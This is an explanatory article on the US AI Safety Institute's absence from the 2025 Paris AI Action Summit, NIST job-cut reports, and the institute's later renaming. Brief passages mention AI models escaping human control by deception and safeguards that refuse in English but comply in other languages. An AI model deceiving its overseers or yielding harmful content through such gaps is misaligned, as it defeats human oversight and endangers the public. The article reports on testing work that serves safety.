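# The absence of US AI Safety Institute staff from the Paris AI Action Summit: the reports and what followed

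## The AI Safety Institute and the summits before February 2025

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 6 February 2025, the news agency Reuters reported that the American delegation to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris that month, would include none of the institute's technical staff. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI seventeen days earlier, the institute's director was leaving, and reports of coming job cuts at NIST followed within two weeks. Many people concluded that the administration was downgrading or closing the institute, but the office survived under new names. Its existence depended less on the executive order than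 many people assumed, which matters a good deal in judging whether the alarm was reasonable at the time.

### A testing office without regulatory power

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023 (law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023), two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to the department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, especially evaluating the most advanced models. It would also develop standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and work with similar institutes in allied countries.

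Three months later, on 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had been one of the main people behind the executive order. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour.

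Kelly gave the fullest account of the institute's job in July 2024, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published it as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute would test models, write guidance and do research, an unusual mix for one government office. She said each activity had to inform the others because so much about AI models was still unknown, including why they produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work. She also said the institute was not a regulator. It could not require a company to hand over a model or follow its advice.

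Whatever influence the institute had on companies came by other routes. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and civil society groups contributed to its work. In the week before the interview, the institute had published draft guidance on how developers could keep others from deliberately misusing their models, for instance to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that a bank's chief technology officer might ask an AI supplier whether it was following the guidance, and Kelly agreed that this was the idea.

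In Executive Order 14110, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of very large models and on the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the amount used to train most models on the market in mid-2024. Kelly explained that the legal authority for this requirement belonged to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and not to the AI Safety Institute. The bureau proposed a rule, but the Biden administration left office without issuing a final one.

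The institute depended on agreements with AI developers for access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the parties would do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks.

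In testing before release, a company lets outside evaluators use a model that is not yet public. The evaluators give it prepared sets of tasks to find out what it can do. Biden's Executive Order 14110 listed the abilities that most worried his administration: making it substantially easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; finding software vulnerabilities automatically and helping to exploit them; and escaping human control by deception. A model with such abilities counted as dangerous under the order even if its developer had added safeguards. Evaluators may also red-team the safeguards, which means attacking them in a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. The US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and send the companies suggestions for improvement, but each company would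 still decide whether to release its model.

The institute did all this with a staff of about 30 in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Its budget is less clear. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) estimated that institutes of this kind typically had around $10 million a year, though the UK institute had about £50 million ($65 million). The Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for fiscal year 2025, but that request covered other AI research, standards and testing as well as the institute.

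### What the institute's existence rested on

In section 4.1 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the relevant tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention an AI Safety Institute. Within 270 days they were to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, set out procedures for red-teaming and help to provide testing environments. Biden also used the order to create other bodies. He set up a White House AI Council in section 12, and in section 4.3 he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish a similarly named advisory committee, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

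Commerce created the institute to help carry out its share of this work. In the week of Trump's inauguration, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* that the order had not directly created the institute, because Commerce had set it up within NIST under powers it had long held. ARI had campaigned for the institute and wanted it to last, but the order's text supports ARI's reading.

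The institute and the order were much harder to separate politically. NIST wrote that the institute existed "at the direction of President Biden". Kelly had helped to shape the order and called it part of the institute's "origin story". On her appointment, she said that the order's tasks would come first, though she hoped to build something that would last. An administration that disliked the order was bound to scrutinize the institute.

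The institute was also vulnerable because Congress had passed no law to protect it. A department that opens an office under its general powers can usually close it under the same powers. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of an October 2024 letter asking Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, had a bipartisan bill that would have done so, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Axios later reported that Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, killed the bill, contending that the Biden administration would use the institute to over-regulate AI. The charge was odd because the institute could not regulate, though guidance can become rules and Cruz may have had that in mind.

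On 24 October 2024, Biden gave the institute a firmer role, this time by name, in a national security memorandum, a type of presidential directive to government agencies. Section 3.3(c), in the copy archived as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), required Commerce to act through the institute as the government's main contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Commerce was also to build a lasting capacity to lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the autonomy of AI systems. Nuclear risks went to the Department of Energy, and other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields.

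Biden had called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, but it was a separate directive, so a later president who rescinded the order would not thereby rescind the memorandum.

### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The British and American governments both launched their institutes at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Vice President Kamala Harris and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni of Italy were among those attending. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On the opening day, Raimondo published the American institute's strategy and announced a network of such institutes, which would meet later that year near San Francisco, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo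 Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The summits had begun to take up other subjects well before the change of administration in Washington. CSIS noted that innovation and inclusiveness had joined the agenda in Seoul, and that safety would reportedly be only one of five topics in Paris.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute served as chair. In their mission statement, the members agreed to work together on research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and bringing in countries outside the group (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

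NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) shows that much of the programme led up to the Paris summit. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had just led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to "closed-domain" hallucination, which means inventing things that are not in a text the model has been given. Small differences in method affected the results, which is a good reason for the people who run the tests to meet in person. The exercise was a pilot for broader joint testing before the Paris summit. The members also meant to discuss a roadmap for their work up to the summit and beyond, and they hoped to present shared principles there on the risks of AI-generated text, images and sound.

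At the same meeting, the US government announced a taskforce, led by the institute, to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce included experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This was a large coordinating role for an office of about 30 people, and it had little to do with summits.

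These plans made it natural to expect the network's chair to send technical staff to Paris, though the fact sheet contained no commitment about who would be in the American delegation. Kelly had encouraged the expectation in July, when she pointed out that the Paris summit had a track devoted to AI safety and said she wanted the San Francisco meeting to feed into it. But in the same interview she also said that San Francisco was for technical experts, while the summits were mainly for getting commitments from leaders and ministers, which gave less reason to expect technical staff there.

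### The position on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, does not mention the institute. The revocation removed the tasks that Commerce had created the institute to support, but left the institute and its agreements with the two companies in place. A month later, Meyer (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that rescinding the order had not undone the creation of the institute.

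Agencies had already finished most of the tasks, so the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the repeal had little practical effect. Some early coverage suggested a larger effect. The summary above *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) said the revocation reversed the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, but it did not reverse the creation of the institute.

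The reviews that Trump ordered threatened the institute. In section 3(b) he told two of his senior policy advisers to examine everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. Section 3(c) gave the National Security Advisor 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to cancel. The memoranda under review included the one that had made the institute the main contact for AI developers. Three days after the first order, Trump signed a second, on AI. Section 5, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), called for an immediate review of all actions taken under Executive Order 14110. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that this order, too, left the institute's future open.

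Three weeks before the Paris summit, the institute still chaired the International Network. ARI expected its staff to carry on unless Trump told Commerce to change course, and thought the institute would at least be renamed, which happened that June.

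## What Reuters reported and what happened in Paris

On Thursday 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, Reuters reported that the American delegation would include no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute. Reuters published a shorter and a longer version of the story. Only the longer version included an explanation from the people who had leaked the news, and that explanation was much more mundane than the one many readers inferred.

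### Who told Reuters what

Three unnamed people told Reuters that no technical staff would go. Two were close to Washington's plans for the event, and the third had been briefed. The two close to the plans also said the administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including representatives of the institute. Someone had evidently planned to send institute staff before the new administration changed the plan, but the change also affected officials from across two departments, of which the institute was a tiny part.

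Only the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) spoke on the record. Its spokesperson said the Americans attending would include Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI. Vice President JD Vance would lead the delegation. The institute did not immediately comment, and neither department immediately responded.

The shorter version of the Reuters report ends there. The Malaysian newspaper The Star published it as *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), and the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald ran the same text.

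Later accounts support what Reuters reported. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li recalled hearing Parker speak at an American embassy event in Paris. None of the summit accounts from Stanford and the think tanks CSIS and RUSI mentions anyone from the American institute being in Paris, either in the delegation or in another capacity.

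### What the shorter version left out

The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld published the longer version of the Reuters report under the title *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*. In it, the people who had disclosed the cancelled trips cautioned that the staff would likely be absent because the Commerce Department was still in transition after the inauguration. They also expected the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States chaired, to be present in Paris, and said American delegates could join its discussions.

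Reuters also reported that the summit was less concerned with the dangers of AI than the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul had been, and that the administration's plans for the institute, by then without a director, were unclear. It added that Trump had revoked a "separate" executive order on AI, a distinction many people were not making at the time.

Summaries could omit these qualifications even when their writers had seen them. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute staff left out of Paris summit delegation* evidently drew on the longer version, since it repeats both the point about the transition and the comparison with earlier summits. But it leaves out the anonymous sources and the whole passage on the Network. It states the cancelled trips as fact and says the transition "may" explain them, without attributing that opinion to anyone. It also drops the word "separate" and links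 the institute's uncertain future directly to the revocation of the order.

*AI's Paris Accords*, in the newsletter AI State, described the decision to send Vance but exclude the institute's technical staff as a sign of a significant shift in American policy towards business and innovation. Vance soon made clear that there was such a shift, but it is less clear whether the cancelled trips were part of it.

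### A snub or an unfinished transition

The Senate did not confirm Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary until 18 February, a week after the summit, so the department had no confirmed secretary when the administration chose the delegation. The institute had no director either, which left nobody senior to argue for its place. The cancellation of Homeland Security's trips also seems to count against a deliberate snub, because the White House had no need to cancel them if it only wanted to keep AI testers out of Paris.

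Attendance did not track how far each agency had got in the transition. Homeland Security had had a confirmed secretary, Kristi Noem, since 25 January, but its officials stayed at home. OSTP had no confirmed director until late March, yet both officials Reuters named worked there. Vance, Parker and Krishnan could all speak for the White House, unlike the institute's testers. Biden had also given both excluded departments a body concerned with AI safety, the institute in Commerce and an advisory board in Homeland Security. Dropping both departments therefore fits a political motive about as well as an administrative one.

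The sources' view of the cause deserves some weight, because anyone who believes them about the cancelled trips needs a reason to disbelieve them about why the trips were cancelled. But the word "likely" suggests that they were inferring the cause, and people close to the planning of a delegation may well prefer an explanation that embarrasses nobody.

The best guess is that the White House wanted its own people to present a new policy and that Commerce was in no position to object. This shows that the institute was a low priority, since the administration could have sent one of the institute's testers no matter who was running Commerce, but it is far from a decision to close or punish the institute.

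### Vance's speech

The summit had less for testers to do than originally planned. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), panels on AI safety disappeared from the official programme at the last minute. A session on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, became a side event. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that participating organisations had hastily moved presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks to hotels around Paris.

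These were French decisions. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and show off French companies, and he invited a far larger crowd. Paris had more than 1,000 participants, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, while the British had capped attendance at Bletchley Park at 100. One British official complained to DGA Group that 950 of the Paris participants were irrelevant to the problems of the most advanced models.

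Vance spoke on the morning of 11 February, on his first foreign trip as vice president. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said near the start, in the recording broadcast by Shivaram (2025) on the US radio network NPR. He said safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". France, the host, had already dropped that title and made safety a minor part of the summit.

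"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He said it would be won by building things such as power stations and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act and its privacy law, the GDPR, for imposing costs on smaller companies. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, also noted a veiled warning about China, in which Vance told countries that buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

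Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the next speech. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, was in the audience. She said on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* that she had expected talk of innovation but was shocked that Vance almost made fun of people with concerns about AI (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025). She found it odd that China's vice premier had sounded more like earlier American officials when he spoke of ethical AI and responsible deployment at a dinner the night before.

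The speech is good evidence of the administration's attitude to AI safety as a political cause, but weaker evidence about the institute, because Vance mainly criticised regulation and the institute was not a regulator. Still, the speech was not reassuring for an office with "safety" in its name, and CSIS reported widespread rumours in Paris that the word would soon be removed from the American institute's name.

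### The unsigned declaration

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

The British government gave its reasons publicly. A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain had brought that subject to the Bletchley Park summit.

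Accounts of the American reasons differ, and they come mostly from press reports and people who followed the negotiations. According to RUSI, the London *Times* reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. Torchio (2025) listed the same three objections in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre. CSIS instead mentioned the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DGA Group said the Americans had also pushed for language critical of China, which the final text omitted.

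These accounts are compatible, since a delegation can dislike several things in a document. On the *Lawfare* podcast, Courtney Lang of the technology trade association ITI suggested a simpler reason: the administration was still new and had yet to write its own plan for AI, so nobody should have been surprised that it did not sign. The Reuters sources had given much the same explanation for the missing officials. It is probably partly right, although a government that bargains over particular phrases has already settled some of its views.

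The US refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence that Washington was rejecting AI safety, although many people read the refusal and the absence of the institute's staff as a single rejection of it. Torchio criticised the declaration for containing no substantial commitments on safety, so there were few such commitments for Washington to reject. Britain, which had the best-funded of the government testing institutes, also refused to sign.

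### The Network's meeting on 11 February

A few hours after Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, the US government hosted a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

AISI Japan described the directors' meeting in *AISIの今年度の取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2025), slides on its work that year, which it presented on 26 March. The United States, as chair, hosted the meeting from 3 to 5 p.m. at the George C. Marshall Center in Paris. The US AI Safety Institute took part online, and the State Department and the White House also sent participants.

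This is the best evidence of what the cancelled trips meant in practice. The institute's staff stayed in America, as Reuters had reported, but the administration did not shut them out of the Network's work. Reuters' sources were also right that American delegates might join the discussions. The Japanese slides are the only source for who took part on the American side, though the people who wrote them were at the meeting and had no obvious reason to misreport it. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, confirms that the Network held its second meeting at the summit but does not name the other participants.

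The Americans also proposed collaboration with companies as a new topic. Some participants wanted the Network to define its purpose more clearly, and the members agreed to concentrate on technical matters. The members hardly discussed admitting new countries. Below the line on American attendance, the slides record an intention to continue the Network's meetings.

The next meeting was to take place in July in Vancouver, during the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to AISI Japan, the United States had proposed that conference in November 2024, while Biden was president, because it wanted the Network to meet alongside scientific events. The choice of an academic conference therefore doesn't by itself suggest a retreat from diplomacy under Trump.

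The chairmanship was less settled. In San Francisco the members had given it to the United States for one year and planned to choose a vice-chair after six months. In Paris they put the choice of the next chair on the agenda for July. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, describe the Network's leadership as undecided between the Paris summit and July, and list the change of administration in Washington among the developments affecting the Network. The other members were evidently unsure how long American leadership would last. People at side events in Paris shared this doubt, according to Stanford HAI.

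### The multilingual tests

In Paris, the Network also released the results of a joint testing exercise. Its members wanted to know whether tests of an AI model give the same results in different languages, and whether an automated grader can mark the answers reliably. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Telugu, and a grader that works well in English may not detect this.

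Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2 27B, from Google. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The members tested them in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

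For the main tests, experts translated or checked questions from three existing sets, producing 6,000 new prompts. The questions concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another language model graded each answer, mainly on whether it raised a safety concern, and flagged outright refusals. People who knew the languages then reviewed the answers and the grades.

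The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions, such as in privacy. The human reviewers were less satisfied and disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially those that may have less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A developer relying only on the automated grades could therefore have thought a model's safeguards were more consistent than they were.

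Even with detailed instructions, human reviewers working in the same language could interpret the same answer differently, and some languages had few reviewers. The reported results came from a single run in each language, although the members had first done several runs in English, Japanese and Chinese to check that the overall results were stable.

In a second set of tests, Britain measured the hacking abilities of Mistral Large using Cybench, a set of 40 practical hacking tasks, and 13,000 prompts supplied by France. The model attempted each item ten times, which made 130,000 attempts on France's prompts and 800 on Cybench in English and Korean. Japan made a separate comparison between English and Japanese.

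The members published lessons about method and warned against treating the results as a verdict on either model's safety. One lesson was that the institutes saved time comparing results because, unlike in the November pilot, they had agreed on the wording of the hacking prompts beforehand and used the same software, the UK institute's Inspect.

In the original report on the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named the United States among the members that had contributed "input and analysis" to the hacking tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources last updated in June 2026, names nine of the Network's ten members as participants and leaves out the United States. The page describes only the tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which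 may be why the Americans are not on its list.

At the San Francisco meeting in November, two months before Trump took office, the members put Singapore and Japan in charge of joint testing. So it also does not mean much that the United States helped lead the pilot but not this exercise.

The original report gives no date for the American contribution. Biden was president for more than eight of the twelve weeks between the San Francisco meeting and the Paris summit, so the institute's staff may have finished their part of the work before the inauguration. We can't conclude from their names on the work that the new administration supported it, or from the Australian list that the administration withdrew. The United States did attend the Network's next meeting, in July, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025).

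## The director's departure and the threatened job cuts

On 5 February 2025, the day before the Reuters report on the Paris delegation, Elizabeth Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving the AI Safety Institute. Two weeks later the news site Axios reported that NIST was about to dismiss nearly 500 people and that the institute "is gutted". NIST dismissed 73 people in early March, and none of them seems to have worked at the institute.

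### Kelly's departure

Kelly wrote that she was confident the institute's future was "bright", Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters. She also wrote in the post, which Meyer quoted in *Fortune*, that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. Departing directors usually write such things, so we can infer little from them about what she expected. Reuters reported no reason for her departure, and she did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

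Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, pointed out that Kelly had strong ties to the Biden administration and to the order that Trump had just revoked. Someone with that background might well leave soon after the other party took power, whether or not anyone pressured her to.

Another news story that day, *U.S. AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025), quoted Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in Biden's White House, who credited Kelly with having "built a startup that got things done within the bureaucracy". It also reported that many people in Washington, including Republicans, had praised the institute's work with companies on voluntary standards.

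Kelly went to Anthropic, one of the two companies that had agreed under her leadership to let the institute test their models. She joined in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, and became the company's head of beneficial deployments.

After she left, neither the institute nor NIST as a whole had a permanent leader, Meyer noted on 20 February. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. The institute director's post was still hard to fill in 2026. The administration hired a director that April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

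### From 497 planned dismissals to 73

Axios was the first to report the job cuts, in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* on 19 February. Unnamed sources told Axios that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Federal workers are typically on probation for their first year or two, or after a promotion, and are easier to dismiss during that time. The administration was firing probationary workers across the government in a campaign led by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

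The planned cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the staff handling incentives for semiconductor manufacturers, and 67% of the staff working on semiconductor research and development. The semiconductor staff administered the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided about $50 billion for the industry. Axios gave no figure for the AI Safety Institute.

The next day, Axios explained the basis for the word "gutted" in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025): most people at the institute were on probation because the office was so new. If NIST had fired every probationary employee, the institute would have lost most of its staff. But even its entire staff of about 30 would have made up only 6% of the 497 planned job cuts, so the plan as a whole had little to do with AI safety. Axios said it was not yet known whether the administration was targeting the institute for its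 work or just firing the people who were easiest to fire.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), also published on 19 February, was more careful. It reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 people and had already told some of them, but that some of its sources said the scope was not final. It said the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

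By 27 February the institute's outlook had improved. Sources told Axios that technical staff, which would include everyone at the institute, might keep their jobs for now. They said that the institute was still examining the national security risks of the most advanced models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

On Monday 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals. If everyone at the institute counted as technical staff, as Axios' sources had said, the institute lost nobody that day.

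| | Reports on 19 February | Dismissals on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| NIST as a whole | 497 people, according to Axios; up to about 500, scope undecided, according to Bloomberg Government | 73 people |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 people | Apparently none, since no technical staff lost their jobs |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted", according to Axios; "could also face cuts", according to Bloomberg Government | Apparently none |

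The forecast of job cuts may have been much more accurate for the CHIPS offices than for the rest of NIST. Nextgov reported one dismissed employee's claim that two thirds of the CHIPS staff had lost their jobs that Monday.

It is not clear why NIST dismissed so few people. On 27 February a federal judge had ruled that the government's personnel office could not order other agencies to fire employees. The National Science Foundation responded by reinstating 84 employees, according to *The Week of Mar 3 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. But Nextgov did not list the Commerce Department among the agencies covered by the ruling, and NIST went ahead with its 73 dismissals. Axios reported that NIST kept some CHIPS employees because they were still paying out money to companies, which partly explains the small number.

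The threat of further dismissals lasted into the spring. On 2 April, 21 Democratic lawmakers urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to halt the proposed cuts. Two weeks later FDD's *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the loss of up to 500 people as still under consideration. By 29 May the danger to the institute seemed to have passed. Axios reported that day, in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, that the institute had narrowly avoided major DOGE cuts earlier in the year.

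### Losses after March

The early reports were wrong about mass firings, but NIST went on to lose more people than Axios had predicted, mostly without firing them. In early 2026 Kevin Stine, the director of its Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). He attributed the losses to measures such as resignations and voluntary deferred departures. They amount to about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 employees NIST had in February 2025.

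Some of the losses were in fields close to the institute's. Stine's laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Its computer security division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than 20% of them within a few months through offers of paid resignation and early retirement, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The division's chief also left.

None of these figures shows how many people left the institute. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the office "has experienced departures", but the report gave no number. Axios noted in March 2025 that government technologists could easily find private employers who wanted their skills. The institute may therefore have lost a substantial part of its original staff even though it escaped the March dismissals.

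### Advocates, industry and Congress

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic AI risks, responded on the day of the first reports. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the plans, "if confirmed", were an "alarming threat". He argued that firing probationary employees would do unusual harm at NIST because the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risk had only recently arrived from the private sector. Dismissing them, he argued, would save a trivial sum and leave the government less able to recognise when AI might create nuclear or biological dangers. Green-Lowe asked the administration for exceptions, and in practice NIST's technical staff were exempted.

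Meyer wrote in *Fortune* on 20 February that the institute seemed "effectively done for", but later in the article he wrote only that the cuts "may prove fatal", and he gave a good reason for doubt. At Lutnick's confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted the United States to set AI standards that the rest of the world would follow, with a "light-touch model" like the one it used in cybersecurity. A commerce secretary with that aim had a use for an office that tested models and wrote voluntary guidance.

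Many opponents of the cuts appealed to competition with China. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". On 10 March the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other technology trade groups sent Lutnick a letter warning that a smaller NIST would make it harder for the American AI industry to lead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). The Center for AI Policy also signed, although it wanted binding safety tests for some of the industry's products. FDD noted that trade associations also valued NIST's light-touch approach, which let American firms help shape international standards without NIST regulating them.

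Democrats in Congress objected. Three House members wrote to Lutnick on 25 February, mainly about semiconductors and China. Senator John Hickenlooper told Axios that weakening NIST would "cede ground to China".

Republicans were divided over the cuts. Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran pushed back against deep cuts to NIST, apparently in private, according to Axios' sources. A week earlier, the offices of Young and Rounds had declined to comment. Young was waiting to learn the administration's plans before reintroducing his bill to establish the institute in law, and he was willing to change the institute's name. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte planned a bill that would call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

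Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took the other side. His spokesperson said Cruz supported Trump's efforts to "refocus" the government's AI work and that the institute was built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" Because this objection was to the institute's purpose, saving money or changing staff would not have answered it.

### How the events became one story

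In its first report on the cuts, Axios mentioned as background that the institute had lost its leader and that its staff had been left out of the Paris summit. Both statements were accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the same people had decided on the cuts, the departure and the exclusion for the same reason. The next day Axios wrote that the administration was "targeting" the institute and connected this with Vance's remark about "hand-wringing". It also said the institute's employees had not been invited to Paris. Reuters' sources, however, had described cancelled trips across two departments and thought the unfinished transition was the likely cause.

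The technology site ZDNET went further in an article that a user posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the title *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. ZDNET called the institute a regulator, which it was not, and said the Paris summit had focused heavily on safety, although France had marginalized the subject. It also said Kelly had stepped down "ostensibly due to political pressure", but cited no source. ZDNET listed her departure and the staff's absence from Paris, then concluded that the cuts would surprise nobody. This argument is close to circular because it uses the earlier events to make an unconfirmed plan seem credible, and the plan to make those events look like preparation for it.

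A commenter on the forum was not surprised that the administration was "getting rid of the safety people", but could not understand why it would also fire the CHIPS staff if it wanted to compete with China. This was a good reason to doubt the story, since hostility to AI safety does not explain dismissals in a semiconductor programme. A government-wide purge of probationary employees explains both sets of dismissals.

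Other writers also made the reports sound more certain when they repeated them. Lawfare wrote that Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss 497 people at NIST, although the number came from Axios' unnamed sources. The Hill reported that the expected layoffs had strengthened old suspicions that Trump would eventually close the institute.

There is no good evidence that anyone forced Kelly out or chose the probationary employees for dismissal in order to weaken the institute. The suspicion was reasonable, though, because an administration that cared about keeping the institute would hardly have let NIST plan to dismiss most of its staff, and Vance and Cruz had both shown contempt for AI safety. By late May the administration was preparing to rename the institute. In an early draft of the press release, which one of Axios' sources had seen, it kept largely the same responsibilities, including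 work with other countries.

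## What became of the institute, 2025 to 2026

In late May 2025, Axios reported that the institute's new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The office stayed within NIST and kept testing models. Over the next eighteen months it took on more work with very little money, and the White House put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive tests.

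### From AISI to CAISI

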